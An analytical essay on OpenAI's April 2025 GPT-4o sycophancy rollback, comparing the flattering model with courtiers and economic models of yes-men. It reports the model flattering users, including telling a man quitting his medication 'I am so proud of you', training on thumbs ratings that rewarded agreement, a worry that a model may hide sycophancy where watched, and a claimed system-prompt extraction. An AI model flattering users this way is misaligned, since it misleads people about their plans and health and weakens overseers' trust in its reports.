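# The April 2025 GPT-4o sycophancy rollback compared with courtiers and yes-men

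## The April 2025 update and the comparison with a court

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default AI model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days and went back to an earlier version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

Users noticed at once, and many made fun of it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, recount that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential." In a more serious case, reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025), a Reddit user told ChatGPT that he was going to stop taking his medication, and it answered, "I am so proud of you." Stories like these reached the press through social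 media, where people tend to post the most absurd replies they get, so they show what the update could produce but not how often it did. Still, OpenAI did not dispute the general picture. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in a post quoted by VentureBeat (2025) that recent updates had made the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying."

In a short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." In a longer post on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company identified a more specific possible cause, a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It called this an early assessment and listed other changes that may have contributed. The user ratings were the part of the explanation that caught people's attention. A chatbot that learns from its users' approval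 and then flatters them resembles the flattering courtier that political writers have warned rulers about since antiquity.

### How OpenAI trains and tests an update

A language model first learns, from an enormous body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then shape how it answers a person who wants advice during post-training, when they use example answers and rewards to change its behavior.

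OpenAI's post-training has two steps. The model first learns to imitate a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, each response gets a score, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. These scores are called reward signals. OpenAI uses several at once because it wants answers to be correct, helpful and safe, to follow its published rules for the model's behavior (the Model Spec), and to please users.

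ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons with its answers, and the rating records whether a user liked an answer on reading it. If the answer encouraged a bad business plan, the user may find out that the plan was bad only months later, when the thumbs-up is already in the data.

How much this matters depends on each signal's weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ChatGPT can answer the question about the cafe in two ways. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 3 on the thumbs signal, while a gushing answer scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90 percent of the weight, the frank answer totals 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 and the gushing one totals 6.3, so training favors frankness. If the main signal has 60 percent, the totals are 6.0 and 7.2, and training favors flattery. The order flips once the main signal's share drops below three quarters. Adding the thumbs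 signal can therefore make training favor flattery even if nobody intends that or changes how the main signal scores answers. OpenAI gave no actual weights, but its explanation is similar. It believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its "primary reward signal," which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI tests each candidate update in several ways before launch. Offline evaluations use prepared sets of questions to test the model's ability in subjects such as mathematics and coding, as well as its chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations mostly test whether a malicious user could do direct harm with the model's help. In hands-on tests, which OpenAI informally calls vibe checks, its experts talk with the model at length and judge whether its manner feels right. An A/B test gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings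 and usage with those of other users.

OpenAI used thumbs ratings in the training reward for the April update, and they are also among the metrics it checks in A/B tests. It was therefore judging the model partly on a number it had just trained the model to raise, which makes a good A/B result weaker evidence than it looks. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, so the vibe check was the most likely place to catch it. Some expert testers did say that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

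### Sycophancy, yes-men and courtier capture

People who write about AI define sycophancy in different ways. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, cites a Stanford paper that describes models which "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy by the model's goal, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Both definitions are hard to apply to ChatGPT's reply to the man who was giving up his medication, "I am so proud of you." The reply contains no false statement about the world, so the definition based on truthfulness hardly covers it. The definition based on the goal does cover it, but nobody can tell what a model's goal is from a single reply.

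Sycophancy is better defined by what the person needed. It is agreeing with, praising or validating someone when the facts or their interests call for correction. This definition includes cheerful endorsement of a dangerous choice but excludes deserved praise, however warm. Applying it requires someone to judge what the facts and interests call for, which is easy with the soggy cereal and much harder with a family quarrel. Anthropic, a rival company, took a similar approach when it measured sycophancy in its chatbot, Claude. Its 2026 criteria, quoted by the software developer and AI blogger Willison, include a willingness to push back and "praise proportional to the merit of ideas."

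A yes-man is an adviser who reports what the person judging him already believes, because his reward depends on that judgment. He can do this without praising anyone. For example, an analyst is a yes-man if he finds out which forecast his director favors and then produces that forecast in a dry table. Incentives can be enough to cause this behavior, even in someone without a weak character, and economists have built formal models of how this works.

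Courtier capture is the state of a decision-maker whose advisers gain by pleasing him and have shaped his picture of the world. A king with one flatterer and nine frank ministers is not captured, because he can still find out that he is wrong. Goldman, a reporter at *Fortune*, came close to capture in a small way when she asked ChatGPT for comments on an outline and it called her material "amazing" and "a game-changer." She admits that it felt good, until she began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever tell her that her ideas were second-rate. She could see only because she stopped to ask that praise given regardless of quality carries no information about the work.

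### Why writers reached for the court

Journalists first used the term "yes-man." SiliconANGLE wrote of a "sycophantic yes-man" on April 30, 2025, Axios' *AI sycophancy* put "digital yes-man" in its headline, and Willison told Goldman that it was like having one "available 24/7." Writers of longer pieces used the older comparison with a king's court. A courtier's rank and income depend on the ruler's favor, and the ruler cannot check most of what he hears, so the courtier benefits from being agreeable whether or not he is right.

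Machiavelli also puts some of the blame on the ruler. He writes in the chapter on flatterers in *The Prince* that courts are full of them because men are "so self-complacent in their own affairs." Flattery succeeds because the listener is already inclined to believe it. In Genealogies of Modernity's *Steering Clear of Sycophants*, historian Elizabeth Stice compares Machiavelli with his contemporary Erasmus, who disagreed with him about most of what a prince should do but agreed entirely about flatterers. Her main point is that few people without power attracted flatterers in the sixteenth century, while chatbots now give everyone one that never tires.

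Huffington (2026) makes the same point in *The Problem With AI Flattering Us*: "Now we're all royals." The flatterers in her comparison are courtesans, while Stice's are advisers. She also cites Plutarch, who wrote around 100 AD that a flatterer imitates the manner of a friend. His observation fits ChatGPT better than most of the court comparisons do, because OpenAI had wanted a supportive personality, and a supportive reply and a sycophantic one can open with the same sentence.

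*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws the comparison with a story that the historian Sima Qian told about China's Qin dynasty. The chancellor Zhao Gao was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would obey him, so he brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some kept silent, some said it was a horse to please the chancellor, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said deer. Niu compares the chancellor to the reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers in place of human judges. Training can penalize a chatbot for correcting the user, as Zhao Gao punished officials for telling the truth, and this leaves the user "confident but empirically blinded."

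Niu overstates the likeness in calling this a precise isomorphism. The Qin officials lied because they feared someone other than the emperor, who could see the deer for himself. ChatGPT flattered the person it was serving, and any penalty for frankness began with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The two cases are still alike in that advisers who are penalized more for honest answers than for pleasing ones stop giving honest answers, whatever they know.

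### Two rulers, two comparisons

The court image covers two separate claims, which differ in who sits on the throne.

In the model-to-user comparison, ChatGPT is the courtier and the user is the ruler, and users' approval of ChatGPT's advice helps determine which kinds of answers become more common. Huffington and most of the press have this version in mind. One important difference is that a courtier studies one king and wins that king's favor directly, whereas a thumbs-up is pooled with other people's ratings and changes the model only when OpenAI next trains it. The user who asked about the soggy cereal cafe, for example, got an answer that strangers' approval had helped shape.

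When the comparison is applied inside the company, OpenAI's decision-makers are the ruler, and test results and staff are their advisers. Stice comes close to this version when she suggests that technology company leaders are so surrounded by sycophancy that they cannot see it as a problem. She offers no evidence for this, and the reporting on April 2025 suggests otherwise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describe staff who objected. The welcome news came from the A/B test, in which users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily.

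OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o. The company narrowed them down by their scores and released the one that did best with users to everyone. Choosing this way can pick a flattering model even if no candidate is trying to please anybody the way a yes-man does to protect his career. It is a little like a king who never rewards flattery but keeps promoting whichever minister he most enjoys talking to.

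OpenAI, like Caesar, had declared itself against flattery. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Goldman that the Model Spec has an entire section on how the model should not be sycophantic. A Bowdoin College page on AI flattery quotes a conspirator in *Julius Caesar* explaining how to manage Caesar: "But when I tell him he hates flatterers/ He says he does." Adler similarly worried that a model told not to be sycophantic may learn to avoid sycophancy only where people would notice.

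The comparison with yes-men is more than a good image only if yes-man theory predicted the April update, and noticing a likeness afterward doesn't count as a prediction. The incentives alone, meaning who rates whom and what the rater can check, must imply that flattery should appear and under what conditions it should get worse. The theory must also add something to what AI researchers already expected. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that a researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

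The theory also has to account for the public's reaction. People in the A/B test liked the new version, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune at the time, guessed that it was "a New Coke phenomenon," after the 1985 recipe that did well in Coca-Cola's taste tests but then caused a customer revolt. These users rejected the flattery over a weekend, whereas kings in the old warnings rarely turn on their flatterers so quickly.

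The other question is whether OpenAI's fixes resemble the ways organizations guard against flattering advisers. Machiavelli thought this was hard because a prince has to let people know that the truth does not offend him, yet loses their respect if everyone may tell it to him. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, and to act on its testers' doubts even when the A/B results look good. How far that resembles protected dissent in a government or a firm depends on who inside the company can invoke the promise and what consequences they face for doing so.

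## What theories of yes-men and flatterers predict

In economists' models of yes-men, an adviser reports to an evaluator who decides the adviser's reward, and both act rationally on what they know. Whether the adviser tells the truth depends on what the evaluator can check and how well the adviser can guess the evaluator's opinion. Older political writers focused on character, mostly the ruler's. The two groups agree on much of what causes flattery but much less on how to prevent it.

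### Guessing the manager's opinion

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, the economist Prendergast (1993) studied firms that use subjective performance evaluation, where a worker's pay depends on a supervisor's judgment rather than on something measurable such as sales. These workers have a reason to conform to their supervisors' opinions, and Prendergast argues that it comes from the firm's own attempt to make them work hard.

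Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes a boss who needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a part in a design. An employee can investigate, and the harder he works, the more accurate his finding will be. The boss has a rougher estimate of her own, and nobody will ever learn more about the true number. She wants to reward careful work but can only compare his finding with her own estimate, so she pays him more when the two are close.

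Paying an employee a bonus for coming close to his boss's estimate makes sense because it gives him a reason to be careful. Both are estimating the same thing, so a careful finding will usually be closer to her estimate than a careless one. But if he has some idea of what she thinks, he can get close to her estimate without relying on his finding.

In an invented example, a manager wants to know how many months a new product will take to build. At first, no answer seems more likely than any other. A worker investigates and estimates 10 months. His error variance, the average of the squared error, is 1, so he is typically off by about a month. The manager has her own private estimate with an error variance of 4, so she is typically off by about two months. A colleague tells the worker that the manager thinks it will take 4 months, but this rumor is slightly unreliable and adds a further error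 variance of 1.

His bonus depends on matching her estimate, so he has to work out what it probably is. He has two clues. His own finding suggests that she thinks something near 10, but with an error variance of 5, because his mistakes and hers both come in. The rumor suggests 4, with an error variance of only 1. The best guess weights each clue by one over its variance:

(10/5 + 4/1) / (1/5 + 1/1) = 6 / 1.2 = 5

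So he reports 5 months, half of the 10 he found. He would have reported 10 if he had heard nothing about her opinion, and 4, the same as hers, if he had known it exactly.

Part of this movement is honest. The manager has some knowledge of the product, so a rumor about her opinion is also weak evidence about the product itself, with an error variance of 5 (her 4 plus the rumor's 1). A worker who cared only about the truth would combine it with his finding and report (10/1 + 4/5) / (1/1 + 1/5) = 9. The move from 10 to 9 is therefore learning, and only the rest, from 9 to 5, is conformity. *Yes-Men and No-Men*, by Kim and Ryu, similarly attributes part of what looks like yes-man behavior to people's inability to ignore the information in another's instruction. So agreement alone doesn't prove flattery; one also has to know what the adviser would have concluded if nobody were paying him to agree.

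The manager expected 4 months and the worker tells her 5, so she is pleased with him. An honest colleague who told her 9 would look careless by comparison, and she would pay that colleague less. She also learns much less from the worker than she believes. If he had reported his finding of 10, she could have combined it with her own estimate and settled on 8.8 months. With his report of 5, she settles on 4.8.

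She might know that her workers do this and try to correct for it, but that helps less than one would expect. She doesn't know exactly what this worker heard, and any correction for his leaning multiplies that uncertainty. The table gives the error that remains after she combines his report with her own estimate as well as possible. Without any report, her error variance is 4. The worker is equally careful in every row, and the rows differ only in how accurately he has heard her opinion.

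| Error variance of the rumor | Worker's report, in months | Manager's remaining error variance |
|---|---|---|
| He hears nothing | 10 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0 (he knows her opinion exactly) | 4 | 4 |

In the last row she is paying for a report that is worth nothing to her, and it agrees with her perfectly.

The rumor also weakens the effort that the bonus was meant to encourage. Suppose the worker's finding has an error variance of 4 if he is lazy and 1 if he works hard. If he has heard nothing, hard work cuts the expected squared gap between his report and the manager's estimate from 8 to 5. Once he has heard the rumor in the example, hard work cuts it only from 0.89 to 0.83, so he has hardly any reason to make the effort.

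### Weaker pay for the sake of honesty

In this simple version the worker reports 5 for any bonus, however small, because he has no scruples about a false report. Most people have some. If he cares equally about staying near his honest estimate of 9 and about matching the manager's likely opinion of 5, he reports 7. If the bonus is tripled, he reports 6, and with no bonus he reports 9. The firm can set only one bonus, and raising it makes him work harder but report less honestly.

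Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive contracts altogether to keep its workers honest. Economists usually explain weak incentive pay by workers' dislike of uncertain income, but in Prendergast's explanation the losses from conformity arise even when workers don't mind risk. Conformity is also likely to make a firm more centralized, as in the example, where a manager who gets little new information from her staff might as well decide by herself.

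Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute how general this trade-off is. They show that a firm can get both effort and truth with the right contract, which they call an integrity contract, and they claim that it removes the loss completely. If they are right, yes-men result from badly designed pay, not from subjective evaluation itself. But their result depends on the firm being able to write the best possible contract, and both a plain bonus for agreeing with the boss and a thumbs-up button are far from that.

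Walter Block, an economist of the free-market Austrian school, objected on different grounds. His *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (2001) argues that the real yes-man problem is in government, because firms that rely on yes-men "lose money and tend to go bankrupt." This is a fair reason to expect less flattery in a business with demanding customers. But bankruptcy is slow, and bad decisions lead to it only if they lose the firm money. If the person being flattered is also the customer, flattery may well be profitable.

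Advisers can also go wrong by disagreeing. Kim and Ryu describe "no-men", who alone know how good their information is and may defy an instruction so that others will think them able. Their argument limits yes-man theory, because wanting to impress an evaluator doesn't always lead to agreement. It does when she rewards closeness to her own view, but an evaluator who admires independence may get staged disagreement, which is also of little use to her.

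### When liking is part of the pay

The manager in Prendergast's model has no favorites and judges workers against her own estimate only because she has no better yardstick. In *Favoritism in Organizations*, Prendergast and Topel (1993) instead let supervisors act on their personal preferences, which leads to arbitrary rewards and puts people in the wrong jobs. They argue that a firm that knows this will make pay depend less on evaluations and hand out rewards by bureaucratic rules, even though everyone can see that the rules sometimes give the wrong result. The firm may also tie wages to jobs, so that promotion is the main way to reward someone.

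Prendergast and Topel warn that watching supervisors more closely can create yes-men too, since the supervisors then have someone to please. Closer monitoring may only move the problem up a level. Abolishing the supervisors' discretion isn't easy either, because supervisors want authority over their subordinates, as Prendergast and Topel add in the version they published in 1996.

*Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016) uses the idea from social psychology that people ingratiate themselves in three main ways: by agreeing with someone's opinions, by presenting themselves as that person would like, and by flattering the person directly. Its model of the yes-man covers only agreement, as Prendergast's does. In April 2025, ChatGPT both went along with people's plans and praised the people themselves. A model of agreement can account for ChatGPT's enthusiasm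 about soggy cereal better than for "I am so proud of you."

In one model, a manager tells a worker her opinion on some issue, as a number between 0 and 1. The worker has his own opinion, which only he knows, and he chooses what to tell her and how hard to work. The closer his stated opinion is to hers, the more she tends to like him, and the more she likes him, the more she inflates her report to the firm about his performance. The firm also observes his work itself and cuts the manager's pay if her report is too far from what it observed. His wage depends on both her report and the firm's observation. He dislikes stating an opinion he doesn't hold, and dislikes it more when he is working hard.

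Under these assumptions the opinion that he states is a weighted average of his real opinion and the manager's:

stated opinion = (k × manager's opinion + h × real opinion) / (k + h)

Here h is 1 plus the cost of his effort. The pull toward the manager, k, is the square of her report's weight in his pay, divided by her penalty for a biased report.

Suppose the worker's real opinion is 0.2, the manager's is 0.8, and h and k are both 2. He then states 0.5, halfway between the two. If the firm doubles the weight of her report in his pay, k rises to 8 and he states 0.68. If her report doesn't affect his pay, k is zero and he states his real opinion, 0.2.

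The square comes from two effects that multiply each other. When the manager's report counts for more in his pay, each point of inflation earns him more. She also has more reason to inflate the report, because she likes him and it now helps him more. A modest increase in the weight of one person's favor can therefore cause a large increase in conformity. The exact square depends on the equations that Rusinowska and Vergopoulos chose, but the direction of the effect depends on them less.

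By contrast, if the firm punishes the manager more severely when her report departs from its own observation, she inflates less, and the worker gains less by agreeing with her. Checking the manager's reports thus makes the worker more honest, even though nobody checks the worker's opinions. Conformity also lowers effort in this model, because Rusinowska and Vergopoulos assume that working hard is more tiring while keeping up a pretense.

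### Pleasing someone who can walk away

Advisers may also distort their advice even when they don't want to be liked and don't know anyone's private opinion. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which project is best. They disagree only about doing nothing, which has some value to the decision-maker but none to the adviser. A consultant advising a company's board is in this position, since the board can always choose to do nothing.

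In their example, project one is worth 1 or 7 and project two is worth 4 or 6, with even odds in each case. Only the consultant knows the true values. Project two is worth more on average, 5 against 4. But an honest consultant recommends project one only when it is worth 7, because at 1 it is worse than project two at either value. When he recommends project two, it is worth 5 on average. A recommendation for project one therefore implies a higher value, even though project one is worth less on average before any recommendation.

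Now suppose doing nothing is worth 5.2 to the board. If the consultant were always honest, the board would always accept project one when he recommended it and always turn down project two. To avoid being turned down, he recommends project one a third of the time when the projects are worth 1 and 4, even though it is worth less to both him and the board. This also makes his recommendations of project two more believable, because he makes them less often when it is worth only 4. The board accepts project two a quarter of the times he recommends it, and project one every time. As a result, it sometimes gets a project worth 1 when doing nothing would have been worth 5.2.

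The pandering gets worse as doing nothing becomes more attractive, and once doing nothing is worth more than 5.5 in this example, the board stops listening to the consultant. Che and colleagues note that a buyer's alternative could be buying from a different seller. This counts against Block's confidence in markets, because a better rival product gives an adviser more reason to recommend whatever the customer will most easily accept, at least until the customer stops believing him. Che and colleagues also find that whenever there is pandering, the decision-maker does better to let the adviser decide than to listen to his recommendations, which suggests a remedy contrary to Prendergast's centralization. But this result depends on the two already agreeing about which project is best, which is unlikely for a king and his courtiers.

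### The adviser who is usually right

Prendergast's yes-man depends on nobody finding out the truth. In *Rational sycophants and catastrophic risks* (2026), the University of Michigan game theorists Axelrod and Page describe a sycophant who can survive even when everyone sees how his advice turned out. This "rational sycophant" backs an action that he expects to do harm, although he gains as much for good advice as he loses for bad. The paper postdates the April 2025 update, but the incentive it describes is much older.

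The plan the adviser supports must have a good median outcome, meaning that it usually works, but a bad average outcome, because its rare failures do so much damage. For example, a plan may gain 1 with a probability of 0.9 and lose 20 with a probability of 0.1. Its average value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so the leader should reject it. Yet an adviser who gets +1 when a plan he backed succeeds and −1 when it fails can expect 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 from supporting it, even though he knows it is bad for the leader.

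The leader sees mostly successes. Suppose a hundred advisers each back five plans that succeed with a probability of 0.9 but lose so much otherwise that backing them is a mistake. About 59 of the advisers will have no failures, and a leader who promotes people with good records will promote many of them. Safe plans, which gain 1 with a probability of 0.9 and lose only 2 otherwise, would succeed just as often. Even a disaster reveals little about how likely it was. This is why Axelrod and Page say that a leader may be unable to tell rational sycophancy from wise counsel.

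In the Ford School of Public Policy's *Behind every overconfident leader might be a 'rational sycophant'* (2026), Page said he had doubted there could be any rational reason for sycophancy beyond sucking up to the leader. Axelrod and Page's historical examples include the Challenger space shuttle, the Vietnam War and General Motors' decision to keep a flawed ignition switch. They show that supporting these decisions may have been rational for the advisers, but not that the advisers reasoned this way, since engineers and generals also make honest mistakes about rare events.

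The rational sycophant also differs from an ordinary flatterer in having no wish to please. He supports the plan because it will probably succeed, and in the example he would support it even if the leader had no opinion about it. He still belongs here because he tells the leader that a proposal is good when it would be in her interest to be corrected, which does the same damage as flattery.

Axelrod and Page's advice is hard to reconcile with Prendergast's. They want leaders to stop rewarding and punishing advisers for outcomes and to judge the depth and coherence of what each adviser contributes, though they admit that leaders can't help favoring people whose advice turned out well. But judging depth and coherence is subjective evaluation, which is where Prendergast's yes-men appear. A leader is exposed to advisers who hide rare disasters if she judges by results, and to advisers who have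 learned what impresses her if she judges by her impression of the argument. Axelrod and Page also suggest a formal procedure that makes everyone consider the worst case, which is less exposed to either problem because everyone has to consider the question whatever the leader thinks of the answer.

A thumbs rating combines the weaknesses of both methods, since it is an opinion and usually comes before the outcome.

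### The ruler's part in it

The evaluators in these models reward closeness or success, and except for the manager who plays favorites, they have no feelings about what they hear. Machiavelli, writing in the 1510s, thought the main difficulty was the ruler's feelings, starting with the self-complacency that lets flattery in. In chapter 23 of *The Prince* he adds that courtiers will look after their own interests unless something forces them to be honest. He thought better advisers wouldn't rescue a foolish prince, because good advice depends on the prince having the sense to ask for it and judge it.

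Machiavelli's solution is for the prince to choose a few wise men and allow only them to speak freely, and only about what he asks. He should question them about everything, listen patiently, and then decide for himself. He should also be angry when he finds out that one of them has held back the truth. In the economists' terms, Machiavelli wants to change what the adviser expects to be punished for.

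The table of reports above suggests that the manager could do something simpler and keep her opinion to herself. Machiavelli gives the example of the emperor Maximilian, who told nobody his plans and asked nobody's advice. When he began to carry out his plans, the people around him learned of them and objected, and he abandoned his plans. This isn't a clean test, because Maximilian could have hidden his opinion and still asked for theirs. But it shows that a ruler can't hide an opinion forever if he has to act on it.

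Erasmus traces flattery back to the ruler's childhood. In *The Education of a Christian Prince* (1516), written for the future emperor Charles V, it starts with the nurses and tutors and continues in grand titles and heroic portraits. His main remedy is to teach the boy to recognize flattery before he has any power. The economic models leave out the damage that flattery can do to the evaluator's own judgment. Prendergast's manager has a rough but independent estimate, and nothing the worker tells her makes her next estimate worse. A prince raised on flattery has a distorted idea of himself, so he judges his advisers partly by what earlier flatterers taught him, and his judgment gets worse over time.

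Neither writer offers evidence in the modern sense. They had watched courts and read ancient historians, and their examples suit their lessons. Their account is useful mainly because it describes how rulers react to frankness, which the formal models barely cover.

### Eight predictions

Together, these theories give eight predictions that can be checked against the April 2025 update. Whether any of them applies to a machine with no career to protect is a separate dispute.

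1. Conformity grows with the weight of the evaluator's opinion in the reward. This follows most directly from Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, in whose model doubling that weight quadruples the pull toward the manager's view. Training that counts user approval more heavily should produce a more flattering chatbot, and cutting the weight back should reduce the flattery. If flattery didn't change with the weight of approval, the yes-man account would be in serious trouble.

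2. Conformity grows with the adviser's knowledge of what the evaluator thinks. This is the mechanism in Prendergast. A person who asks a chatbot whether a plan is any good should get a franker answer than one who first explains how excited he is about it. Some of that difference would be legitimate, as with the step from 10 to 9 months, because a person's opinion can carry real information.

3. It is worst where the evaluator cannot check the answer. In the set-up that Overcoming Bias describes, the boss falls back on her own estimate only because nobody will ever know more. If there were an even chance that the truth would come out and decide the worker's bonus, his best report in the example would rise from 5 to 7. Flattery should accordingly be rarer in arithmetic than in advice on a business idea, and especially common in questions about the user's own character or relationships.

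4. The evaluator's satisfaction hides the problem. In the worked example the manager is happiest with the report that tells her least, and Axelrod and Page reach a similar conclusion about leaders who see their advisers' results. High ratings and a good A/B test are therefore what one would see if the advice were excellent and also if it were flattering. The prediction would fail if users reliably marked flattering answers down.

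5. Rare, severe harms do not show up in a count of approvals. This comes from Axelrod and Page as well. A thumbs-down from someone who was badly hurt by an answer counts the same as one from someone who found it dull, and the person who was hurt may never press the button. Even a very large set of ratings can miss such harms, because the trouble lies in what each rating records.

6. Evaluators resent frank replacements. Machiavelli is the main source, since a prince who has to work to convince people that the truth doesn't offend him must usually be offended by it. The closest thing in the formal models is Rusinowska and Vergopoulos' manager, who tends to like a worker less the further his stated opinion is from hers. When a company replaces a flattering adviser with an honest one, some of the people he advised should ask for the flatterer back.

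7. Flattery goes to those with the power to reward it. Machiavelli and Erasmus wrote about princes for this reason, and in Rusinowska and Vergopoulos' model a worker whose manager doesn't play favorites is better off giving his real opinion. For ChatGPT, the prediction is that flattery will be aimed at whoever supplies the ratings. Because OpenAI pools those ratings, the flattery should suit the typical rater, and it may strike other users as ridiculous.

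8. The cure is to rely less on opinion, and it costs something. Prendergast's firm gives up some effort when it drops incentive pay, and the one in Prendergast and Topel puts up with rules that it knows are sometimes wrong. A company that stops training on user approval should likewise expect to lose some real information about what people find helpful. Ewerhart and Schmitz disagree, since their ideal contract gets honesty for free. A fix that removed the flattery and cost nothing in usefulness would be evidence for their side.

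## OpenAI's own account of how the update was trained and withdrawn

Only OpenAI knows how it trained the April update, so any test of the predictions about rewards must start with what the company chose to publish, mainly its posts of April 29 and May 2, 2025.

A company that explains its own failure has inside knowledge but also a reputation to protect. Some of OpenAI's statements are credible because they make it look bad, and a company is unlikely to invent such things. These include its May 2 admissions that it lacked a sycophancy test and that testers had doubts, and its judgment that launching was "the wrong call." The dates of the rollout and the rollback are also reliable, since users and reporters could check them.

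OpenAI's explanation of what caused the flattery is weaker evidence than its account of what it changed. OpenAI wrote the explanation within about a week of the launch, outsiders can't check it, and a bad mixture of training signals is less embarrassing than a deliberate choice to put engagement first. The explanation may still be correct. But OpenAI knows whether it added a thumbs signal to the training, whereas it would need an experiment to find out whether that signal caused the flattery, and neither of its posts describes one.

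### Rollout and rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. In its release notes, OpenAI said it had changed when GPT-4o saves memories, improved its problem-solving in science and mathematics, and made "subtle changes to the way it responds." The notes contain nothing about user ratings. Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also admitted that it "glazes too much," slang for heaping on praise, and promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), which first reported on the update on April 26.

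OpenAI says it spent the next two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older version overnight, and paying users got it on Tuesday, April 29, the day OpenAI published the short post.

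### The system prompt

The instructions OpenAI changed on Sunday night are called the system prompt, which is text that a developer places ahead of every conversation and that users normally don't see. OpenAI's posts don't give the wording of either version. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its system prompt.

Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared the two versions Pliny extracted. The earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference, and to "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement told it to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." The exact wording is uncertain because a model can garble its instructions when someone extracts them.

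For a few days, the line about the user's vibe seemed to be the cause of the sycophancy. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, had posted that the company launched with a system message that "had unintended behavior effects" and had since "found an antidote." The April 29 post didn't mention the line, and without a denial, Willison chose to believe that removing it was part of the fix. He later added a correction to his comparison. OpenAI had confirmed that the phrase wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt much longer.

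An old instruction can't explain a new problem by itself, but it could have contributed, because a model that mildly matches the user's mood after one round of training may do it extravagantly after the next. OpenAI says it changed the prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly," but it gave no figures, so outsiders don't know how much the new wording helped. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, doubted that prompting could do much, since training had built the flattery into the model. OpenAI apparently didn't think the new prompt was enough either, because it began withdrawing the model the next day.

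### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates the result. In the May 2 post, it says the April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined."

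This can happen without any mistake in the separate tests. In the invented example of the soggy cereal cafe, the frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 3 on the thumbs signal, while the gushing answer scores 6 and 9. At first, only the main signal counts. One change gives the thumbs signal 20 percent of the weight. Another improves the model's memory, so that its praise mentions details of the user's life. This makes the gushing answer look more relevant and raises its scores to 6.5 and 10.

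| Changes included | Frank answer | Gushing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Thumbs signal only | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| Better memory only | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Both | 7.0 | 7.2 |

Training favors the frank answer when either change is made alone, but the flattering answer when both are made together. A team that tested each change separately would have no warning of this unless it noticed how much the frank answer's lead had shrunk.

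OpenAI's evidence that the changes were harmful only in combination is thin. A change "looked beneficial" if it did well on the tests that OpenAI ran, and none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. A single change that made the model much more flattering could therefore have looked beneficial. OpenAI's observation is equally consistent with the training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings having done nearly all the damage.

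OpenAI says the thumbs signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It qualifies its claim that the primary reward signal was weakened with "we believe," and adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw."

Adding any training signal reduces the influence of the existing ones, even if the new signal has nothing to do with flattery. A signal based on users' approval may also reward flattery directly. OpenAI mostly attributes the model's sycophancy to the loss of influence, and describes users' preference for agreeable answers only as a likely amplifier. Yes-man theory is about that preference. If OpenAI had diluted the primary signal with a score for good grammar instead, the model might still have become more flattering, without any evaluator's vanity being involved.

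OpenAI doesn't explain how memory or fresher data, which aren't reward signals, would weaken its primary reward signal, or say what that signal measures. If the signal "had been holding sycophancy in check," something else in training must already have been pushing the model toward sycophancy before April.

### What the two posts blame

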